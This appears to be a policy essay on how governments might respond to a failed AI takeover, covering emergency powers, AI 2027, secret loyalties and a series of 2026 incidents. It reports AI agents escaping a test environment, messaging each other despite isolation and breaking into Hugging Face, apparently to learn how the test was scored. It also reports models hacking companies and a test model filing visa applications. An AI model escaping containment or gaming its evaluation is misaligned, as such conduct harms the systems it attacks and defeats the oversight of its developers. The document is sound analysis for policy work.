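Exclusive access would probably come first, because restricting the best models to a few vetted people is a natural precaution. Singular loyalty could follow from the demand for obedient systems, since someone has to decide whose orders count and a head of state could argue that his should. Forethought describes a case in which developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would carry out his illegal orders.

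The effect on secret loyalties is harder to predict. If a government replaced every suspect system at once, the supplier of the replacements would have an unusual opportunity to build secret loyalties into them. But investigators would be looking for hidden goals more carefully than before. In *AI 2027*, some of OpenBrain's leaders consider making its AI secretly loyal to them, but they are discouraged partly because the methods for catching a plotting AI would also expose a secret loyalty.

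A failed takeover also makes AI less useful to a would-be ruler, at least for a while. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that people are less likely to stage a coup with systems that are obviously misaligned. A leader who had just seen an AI system turn on its developers would be rash to replace his bodyguards with a similar one. A ruler's advantage after an ordinary failed coup is greatest at first and then fades, but the danger from humans after a failed AI takeover could be fairly low in the first weeks and then grow as engineers produced systems that a leader could trust. A legislature that judged emergency powers by how leaders used them in the first month could therefore miss the later danger.

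Containment measures also differ in how much power they give to the people who carry them out. Switching off a data centre denies its computing power to everyone, while confiscating it transfers that computing power to someone else. *AI 2027* calls a moratorium the easiest agreement to verify, because inspectors only have to check that the chips are off. But a moratorium would be extremely expensive, and a country that feared a foreign rival would be reluctant to adopt one alone.

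Surveillance is harder to limit in this way, because searching for hidden copies requires knowing what other people's computers are doing. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that when governments keep AI systems introduced in a crisis, such as contact-tracing apps or expanded predictive policing, exceptional authority comes to seem normal. A monitoring system that looks for rogue AI can probably also find a dissident's server, unless its designers restrict what it reports.

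### What carries over from failed coups

*The Rush to Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, 2023) calls failed coups "information-revealing events". The ruler, his inner circle and potential plotters would learn only some of the same lessons from a failed AI takeover.

A leader would certainly learn from a failed AI takeover that the threat was real. But it would be a threat to almost everyone, so he would have a weaker personal motive to concentrate power than if a colonel had tried to take his job.

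A leader would learn much less about disloyalty from a failed AI takeover than from a failed coup. The takeover attempt would mainly show which computer systems are unreliable, and switching those off removes no rivals. It would expose disloyal people only if some had helped the AI system or refused to act against it.

Insiders might be more afraid after a failed AI takeover than after a failed coup. Ministers, generals and opposition politicians would all have lost power if the takeover had succeeded, so they would share a reason to accept measures they would normally resist. This may be the most important similarity to a failed coup, because an elected leader needs their consent more than a dictator does.

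The defeat of an AI system might discourage human plotters, especially if the leader controls the systems that won. But it might not discourage other AI systems, and developers could unintentionally train later ones on detailed accounts of how the first attempt failed.

Personalism did not surge after failed assassination attempts or the start of civil wars. If that pattern holds for AI, whether a failed takeover would concentrate power depends largely on where the AI system was operating and whether the government accuses any humans.

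| What happened | Closest precedent | What a leader could do about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system ran outside the state, and nobody accuses a human of helping | Assassination attempt or civil war | Little, since no official is to blame |
| It ran inside the army or a ministry, without human helpers | Partly a coup | Dismiss the officials who bought or supervised it |
| The government accuses officials or company employees of helping it | Failed coup | Purge the accused and people connected with them |

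The last case is the most worrying because the accusation would be easy to make and hard to disprove. An AI system could manipulate people who didn't know its plans, so innocent and guilty helpers might leave the same records. A government could treat long conversations with the system, or a job at the company that built it, as signs of collaboration, much as Turkish courts treated use of the messaging app ByLock. If the system had many millions of users, the government could find such signs for almost anyone.

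The evidence on personalism comes from dictatorships, so it would apply more directly in China than in the United States. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI safe and controllable. China's emergency law already divides a response into phases, from prevention to reconstruction. Such preparation could make a loss of control less likely, but it wouldn't help anyone determine whether a leader had used the response against rivals in his own party.

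Even if a failed AI takeover gave a leader less immediate power than a failed coup would, he might keep it longer. After a failed coup, the leader still needs officers to command his troops, and his rivals can organize among those officers. If AI systems could do the officers' work, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, there would be no officers left to organize against him.

### Who could gain

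A head of state begins with the widest legal powers and usually commands the army, but may share the blame if the government had used the AI system. Security agencies would also be in a strong position, because they would search for copies of the system and hold most of the evidence. They could gain power at the president's expense, as General Suharto did in Indonesia, especially if the president depended on them to know whether the danger was over.

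In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, the company that built the rogue system, gains influence at its competitors' expense. It has the most capable systems, and the president wants to stay ahead of China, so he uses the Defense Production Act, an American law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The other companies agree because their leaders get a place in the combined project.

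Control passes to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve changes to the document that specifies how the AI should behave, and members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI. These rules make it harder for one member to plot against the rest, but they don't protect anyone outside the committee.

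In *AI 2027*, the committee gives both main parties the same access to superhuman advice during the 2028 election. Some members do this on principle, and others because they fear a whistleblower. The opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AI, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. *AI 2027* leaves open what happens next. The committee might split and let Congress share its power, or it might use the AI to end democracy and rule indefinitely.

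"AI 2027" is a set of informed guesses. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but this ending was chosen to show humans staying in control and isn't a recommendation. The scenario also supports the argument about failed takeovers less than it first appears to. The government creates the committee partly because it already thinks OpenBrain is too powerful, and the president merges the companies to protect an American lead, not to prevent a second attempt. The same merger could have happened without a rogue AI system. The scenario is still useful because it shows how a small group could acquire this much power through a series of decisions that were each legal and defensible, before any of its members had decided to seize it.

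An international body would probably be the slowest to gain power, because governments would first have to agree on its authority. One country's leader would also find it harder to use the response for his own ends. But if the body held the only advanced AI systems in the world, no outside rival could restrain it. One country could also control a body that was international in name. By the end of *AI 2027*, countries are joining a world government that uses the United Nations brand but is obviously under American control.

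### Whether warnings already serve the companies

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks talk of AI catastrophe already helps AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future disasters, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

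Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules, and within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events are consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with executives who were sincerely worried and unwilling to stop before their competitors did. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked than that they planned it together.

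A failed AI takeover would weaken his complaint about distraction, since the danger would no longer be hypothetical. His point about expertise would matter more, because the company responsible would know its system best and could offer to fix the problem in return for money, legal protection or control over its competitors' models. OpenBrain gains similarly in the scenario.

### Whether the response would be too weak

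Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do too little. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help them develop a plan for slowing down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They presumably don't expect their companies to slow down without that help. A government that fears losing a race with China might also treat a failed takeover as a technical fault and let development resume within weeks. Even in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the slowdown would not have happened if two committee members had voted differently.

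If this is right, warnings about excessive emergency powers could do harm by discouraging a response that is already too timid. But a response can be weak towards AI companies and still strengthen the executive branch. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a mild example from spring 2026. Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, while the administration discussed an executive order creating a working group of company executives and government officials. Legislatures would have had less say, and the companies might not have faced stricter rules.

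A strong response can also spread power. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would do this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and dividing power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a verified agreement between the United States and China that keeps the whole process reversible. The plan shows that slowing AI doesn't logically require a single controller. However, somebody would have to inspect data centres and punish violations for well over a decade, and the inspectors could become powerful too.

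### Whether preventing a second attempt needs central control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most general argument for stronger control. His vulnerable world hypothesis says that technology may reach a level at which civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless people change how they govern it. He says the danger currently exists because states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when they have strong reasons not to, and so many people have different motives that someone will probably use any destructive technology that becomes available. In the passage reproduced in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, he concludes that this gives some reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing.

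This argument applies well to a failed AI takeover. Suppose 200 organisations could rebuild the defeated system, and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year through carelessness or malice. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would rebuild it that year would be about 87 per cent. With five organisations, it would be about 5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why spreading advanced AI widely could make a second attempt more likely, even though it protects against human tyranny.

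Bostrom's claims are more cautious than some of his critics suggest. The Next Web (2019) lists four ways he sees to make such a world safer: restricting technology, reducing the variety of human motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. It adds that he does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. He also discusses their disadvantages. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns about relying too much on governance.

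A failed takeover would provide evidence for both sides of that disagreement, because it would show that an AI system could try to seize control and that existing defences could stop it. Governments would need to know how close the attempt came to succeeding and whether the defence relied on luck.

How much control governments needed would depend largely on what hardware a dangerous system required. If it could run only in a few dozen very large data centres, inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone. If it could run on a few ordinary computers, preventing a second attempt might require the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes, and the risk of tyranny would be much greater. Technical progress tends to reduce the computing power needed to run a given level of AI, so a government that began by inspecting data centres could end up needing to monitor ordinary computers.

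Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept part of this argument. They advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. A failed AI takeover is the kind of event that would lead officials to say a centralised project is necessary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which sets out how such a project might work, proposes response plans for internal power grabs, stolen models and attacks by other countries.

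Bostrom's argument is about how much control is necessary, not who should exercise it. Five licensed laboratories under separate inspectors could keep a dangerous system away from the other 195 organisations just as well as one laboratory under the president could. A leader who says only he can prevent a second attempt would have to explain why the separate inspectors could not.

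## Emergency powers over AI and their use after the incidents of 2026

An American president responding to a failed AI takeover would rely on laws that Congress wrote for wars, sanctions and industrial mobilisation. In 2026 the Trump administration used legal powers against AI developers, but mostly under procurement and export law, which did not require it to declare an emergency. It had used the strongest of these powers by the end of June, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

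### What the law already allows

The table compares the main American emergency powers with the European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It uses California as the example of a state because several leading AI companies have their headquarters there.

| Power | When it applies | What it allows | When it ends | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
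| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which the Act does not define | Use of emergency powers in other statutes, which he must name | After a year, unless he renews it | Congress can vote to end it, but he can veto the decision |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes in substantial part from abroad | Blocking transactions and freezing property in which foreigners have an interest | With the emergency | As above, and the courts |
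| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president considers it necessary for national defence | Making companies fill government orders first, allocating materials and services, collecting information | Most powers lapse unless Congress renews them | The courts |
| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | For radio, war or another national emergency; for wires, war or the threat of war | Closing or taking over stations and facilities | For wires, at most six months after the threat of war ends | Owners can sue for compensation |
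| California Emergency Services Act | The governor finds a disaster or extreme peril, which can include cyberterrorism | Commandeering private property for payment, suspending some statutes | No fixed date | The legislature can end it |
| EU AI Act | No emergency needed | Demanding documents, testing models, requiring safety measures, restricting or withdrawing a model, fines | Permanent | The EU's Court of Justice |

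The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is very broad. Rozenshtein points out that Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the older law from which Congress later developed it. But the threat has to come in substantial part from abroad, and an AI system that an American company built and ran in Virginia would not obviously qualify. A president could argue that copies had reached foreign servers, and courts rarely question such a finding. Courts are less deferential about what the Act lets a president do. The Supreme Court held in Learning Resources v. Trump in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the Act to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models.

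The Defense Production Act is easier to use because the president doesn't have to declare an emergency or point to a foreign threat. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act mainly lets the government make companies produce things, so a president could use it to obtain computing power to search for rogue copies. It is less clear that he could use it to make a company switch a system off.

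Section 706 comes closer to letting the president shut down an AI system. But Congress wrote it with telephones and radio in mind, so courts would have to decide whether a data centre is a facility for "wire communication". The president must also proclaim a war or the threat of one before using the power over wire communication, so he would have to describe the AI system, or somebody behind it, as an enemy.

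A president might instead claim that the Constitution itself lets him act. Harry Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court stopped him. That ruling is the closest precedent for seizing a data centre without a statute.

State powers are largely untested in this area. Thirty-five state constitutions have provisions for keeping government running after a catastrophe, most of them from the Cold War, but legislatures have rarely invoked them and judges have not settled what they permit. Many legislatures took authority back from their governors after the Covid-19 pandemic. A governor could act against a data centre in her state, but she could do little about copies of the AI elsewhere.

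The European Commission has the most specific powers. It can demand access to a model to test it, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But these powers apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a prototype that a developer uses only internally. An American developer could also leave the European market and keep running the model in the United States.

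### The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, without company rules that might limit lawful military uses. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its consent. These threats are hard to reconcile, because officials would be labelling the software dangerous while treating it as indispensable.

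Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had never before done this to an American company, according to Quartz (2026), and it relied on two statutes that Congress wrote to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

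Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon exclude a company from contracts for certain national security systems without telling it first or hearing its side. Courts can review such a decision only in very limited ways, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The Pentagon may use the section only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but it seems it could simply have ended the contract.

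This dispute matters for what might follow a rogue AI incident, although it did not involve one. A company that refuses certain uses of its systems can act as a check on the government, much as an officer can by refusing an order. The government had a fair argument that lawful military decisions belong to it, because the check is private and nobody elected Amodei. But in June Trump told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Suppliers that want government work now have a reason to drop such limits before anyone has written public rules to replace them.

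### Export controls and vetted users in June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computers. Developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before they give it to "trusted partners". The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

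About two weeks later the government went much further, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Officials had then asked Amodei to withdraw both models, but he refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify it. After the controls were imposed, Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time, so it removed public access worldwide.

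White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the government retreated. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. On 30 June it lifted the controls, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

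The government had a specific danger in mind and gave up the controls within weeks, which is better than governments did in most of the emergencies described earlier. The problem was the legal process. Four members of Congress from both parties had to write to Lutnick to ask what law he was relying on. Export controls normally rest on a 2018 statute that exempts them from most of the judicial review other agency decisions face. The firm Legion LegalTech sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI policy in 2025 and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Amodei himself accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and had called for mandatory testing by third parties.

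OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got similar treatment without a legal order. At the White House's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small set of organisations the government had vetted, and released them to everyone about two weeks later. A White House official then said that "no such permission is required or granted". If that is right, OpenAI had no government decision to challenge in court, even though it had changed its plans because the government asked.

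### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computers when the agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack was not a takeover attempt, and METR concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

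Still, some features of the break-in would matter after a real takeover attempt. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The public therefore heard first from the victim, which could not have happened if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI also said that it had deliberately not enabled safeguards for the test, so the break-in is weak evidence of how its models behave with safeguards on. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies, also during tests of how dangerous they were, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

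Several measures that look like responses to the break-in were already under way. The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover, two days before Hugging Face's disclosure. The June order had required it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but they had published a draft bill on the same subject in June. That draft would have required large developers to undergo two independent audits a year and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

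*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists two of the other bills from the week that OpenAI admitted responsibility. Senator Mark Warner proposed testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, which has a sponsor from each party, would make developers keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Requiring developers to keep such a switch grants less power than authorizing someone to order its use. After a takeover attempt, people would argue over who holds the power to give that order.

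### An accord and a task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Under the accord's four commitments, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and appoint a committee of independent directors to receive the reports.

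The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". RedState, a conservative site that welcomed the accord, pointed out that it sets no standards for an auditor to apply. Under the four commitments, auditors report to the company's own directors. A board that read about a serious near miss could keep it from Congress without breaking any of the commitments.

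On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. It is made up of officials and has no troops. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The FTC used to have some independence, but in June the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss its commissioners at will, so he can now remove any of the four.

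The task force's job is to review how the government learns of AI incidents and recommend ways to strengthen its response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force gets no new powers under this wording, but its leaders have an incentive to find wider uses for old ones, as the government did when it applied export controls to Anthropic.

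The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work, so it should finish by mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents, and the Pentagon's technology chief is to build a reporting system. Stan mentions no penalty for companies that report late.

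A reporting system would be useful after a failed takeover because the government would learn of an attempt earlier. But it would also give Clayton an unusual combination of roles. As intelligence chief he would help tell the president how much danger remained, and as head of the task force he would recommend how the government should respond. Rossiter's rules were meant to keep such roles apart. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring companies to send it the same reports.

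### Congress after the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and wants stronger rules, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong AI law could probably get the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, but that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees some signs that whistleblower protection, kill switches and mandatory reports to Congress could get that many votes.

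Lawmakers were also considering much broader powers. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, with a companion in the House, would pause AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process exists. Penalties would run up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to cover more incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe.

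More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. It has no formal power to demand documents and will rely on its members' contacts in companies and the intelligence agencies. Even so, it could give Congress an account of an incident that doesn't come only from the White House.

Congress was also trying to limit the president's discretion over the chips that AI systems run on. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting it access to them. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against Chinese developers who rented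 restricted chips through data centres abroad.

Trump also influenced the industry without using emergency statutes. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November during a scandal, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to change their minds, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days after he left. Rules about ending emergencies would not have applied to this pressure.

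### Who gained authority

In 2026, authority over AI moved mostly to security and trade officials who answer to the president. The Commerce Department showed that it could take a model away from users around the world. The White House helped decide who could use GPT-5.6, and the NSA gained the job of deciding which models deserve special treatment. Congress gained little authority because its main proposals had not become law as of November.

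The break-in at Hugging Face can't have caused most of this shift, which happened before it. After July the government mainly asked for promises and reports. This is some evidence for the view that governments will respond too weakly to AI incidents. But Trump had political reasons for restraint, because he argued that tighter regulation would help China. An attack on one company's servers also frightened far fewer people than a takeover attempt would. The same officials might ask for much more after an attempt to seize power stations, and they now have experience using export and procurement law quickly.

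These powers are informal, which makes them easier to drop and harder to contest. Lutnick ended the export controls with a letter and could presumably reimpose them just as quickly, whereas Turkey's government wrote many of its emergency measures into permanent law. In 1989 the Philippine Congress published a list of the powers it was temporarily granting President Aquino, but in June 2026 neither AI companies nor the members of the US Congress who wanted to object had such a list to consult.

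Companies also kept considerable authority. Under the accord they choose their own auditors, and OpenAI decided for itself how to release its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In September it limited Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Whether the restrictions create exclusive access

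The restrictions of 2026 created exclusive access only in part and, in two of the three cases, only briefly.

| What users lost | Who decided | Who kept access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Roughly 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories, after a period of negotiation | Vetted access lasted four days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | A small set of vetted organisations | About two weeks |
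| Astra's strongest cyber functions | OpenAI | A small group of testers | OpenAI plans to widen access |

The case for restricting Astra's cyber functions is strong. A tool that finds weaknesses in a hospital's computers helps an attacker at once, while the hospital needs time to repair them. If testers get the tool first, they can find and fix some of those weaknesses before criminals find them. The restriction also leaves other users with the rest of the model, so the testers gain an advantage only in hacking. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list hacking among the ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

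Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion piece about the June order, argues that secrecy will favour insiders. The government says the order will help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but these institutions have no staff with security clearance, and the tests that decide which models the order covers are classified. The piece overstates how settled the system is, since participation is voluntary. But it makes a good point about who can take part, because a small hospital has no practical way to show that it should be a trusted partner.

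Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Nvidia and other companies that promote open AI tools say that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, helped end the breach at Hugging Face. These companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, and one incident doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers. But it suggests that the victim of a rogue AI system may need a capable model that neither its developer nor the government can switch off. Restrictions may not keep the most capable models from foreign governments either. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing American models, in which case restrictions would leave the public with less access to them than a rival state has.

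Even before any government acts, a developer's staff have exclusive access to each new model until its release, and one of the models in the July break-in was an internal prototype. The June order lets the government share this early access for up to 30 days. That gives an official little time to gain an advantage if outsiders soon receive the same model. The delay becomes more dangerous if models improve much faster, or if officials keep extending it after a frightening incident.

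The number of users matters less than whether any of them could restrain the people in charge. The Commerce Department had approved every one of the hundred organisations and could have withdrawn its approval. Lau and colleagues describe a list made up of companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. A congressional committee that wanted to check the government's claims about Mythos 5 during those four days would have had to ask one of these organisations for help.

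## Writing emergency powers over AI that end

In June 2026 members of Congress had to ask which law the US government had used to cut off access to two AI models. A legislature can avoid this by writing emergency rules for AI before an emergency. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies and governments agree on emergency procedures in advance. The paper is about systems that a developer uses only internally, and a takeover attempt could well begin with one of them.

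Whoever drafts such a law faces six choices:

| Choice | Strict option | Loose option |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies that an attempt happened | A panel outside the executive, using evidence it can test | The president, advised by the security agencies |
| What the government may do | Switch off particular systems and sites | Take any necessary measure, including confiscation |
| Who may use the most capable systems meanwhile | Several groups that can restrain one another | People the executive has vetted |
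| Who reviews the response | Outside experts who can examine the AI systems themselves | Officials or the developer, in written reports |
| When the powers lapse | Each on its own fixed date | When the president says the danger is over |
| What happens to seized property and dangerous models | Return or destruction by a deadline, with proof | The government decides later |

### Certifying the attempt

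Letting the president certify a takeover attempt is faster, because security agencies can brief him within an hour, while a panel of experts must first find out what happened. But if the alleged attempt took place inside a data centre, a president who alone interprets the computer logs could declare an emergency over an ordinary malfunction.

A law can use both options in turn. The president could act alone for seven days, which is ample time to cut the power to a building. These powers would then lapse unless a panel certified that a takeover had been attempted and parliament approved the emergency. The government and the opposition could each name two of the panel's five members, and the highest court could name the fifth.

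The panel needs a narrow question, such as whether an AI system tried to take control of computers, weapons or infrastructure without authorisation. It should also ask whether a person was behind the attempt, since an official or company executive could order an attack and blame the AI. To answer these questions, it needs the original logs and a preserved copy of the system. Forethought suggests that developers calculate a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training it and store the fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, so a match shows that investigators have the model the developer trained, though not why it acted as it did.

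Certification has failed if the panel sees only summaries, or if the main witness is an AI system that answers to the president.

### Switching off and taking over

Any list of permitted measures will miss something. For example, a power to close data centres might not cover an AI system running on hijacked office computers. This is the best argument for a general power to do whatever is necessary, like the one the Philippine Congress put at the end of its list in 1989. But a general power would also let a government confiscate data centres as well as close them.

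Drafters can make it easy for officials to stop a system but hard for them to use it. Officials could close any site where they had evidence of the rogue system, as long as they gave the panel their reasons within a few days. They would need a separate vote to restart the site or use its computers themselves. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. Data centres could have the same kind of switch.

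Forethought also considers banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Its tentative version would still allow the weapons to be used domestically against AI systems, an exception a government could invoke as soon as a takeover attempt began. Because people work in data centres, the law should leave any occupied building to human soldiers and police.

One sign of failure is that a site closed for safety starts drawing electricity again without a vote. Another is that officials close sites where nobody has found a trace of the system.

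### Who may use the best systems meanwhile

Letting only vetted officials use the remaining advanced systems reduces the risk that someone will leak or misuse them. But the executive does the vetting, so the restriction also gives it exclusive access. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers give their staff different levels of access according to need and possibly security clearance. This makes sense inside a company, but in a national emergency the president's agencies would grant the clearances and could keep legislators out. Parliament should therefore choose some of the users itself, including some from the opposition.

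Forethought recommends giving different people access to different AI abilities. Few people need an AI system that designs weapons, but several public bodies should oversee those who use it. Tools for breaking into computers should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Auditors and a developer's employees need the strongest tools for AI research, because otherwise a few insiders could give an AI system a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect. Political and strategic advice should reach the most people, since a leader who alone had it could outmanoeuvre everyone else. If a system is too dangerous for the public, trusted outsiders should have the same access as the head of state, or at least see records of how the head of state uses it.

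Equal access also depends on computing power. If the president's staff can run a million copies of a system and parliament's experts can run ten, the experts will not be able to check much of what the staff produce, so the law should also divide up computing time. These rules are probably failing if the number of users shrinks while officials say the danger is receding.

Forethought and Rozenshtein both propose training AI systems to follow the law, so that they would refuse a leader's illegal orders. Rozenshtein concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. Teaching this would be especially hard for emergencies, when a decree may contradict the constitution. Forethought finds problems with every way of settling such conflicts. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain too much power. If it defers to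 a committee, the committee could use the AI to take over. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole.

An expiry date is easier to apply than most legal rules. Developers could train government AI systems to refuse any order that relies on an expired emergency power, unless the systems receive proof that parliament has renewed it. This would stop only one kind of illegal order, but that kind matters most for ending an emergency.

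### Reviewers with technical access

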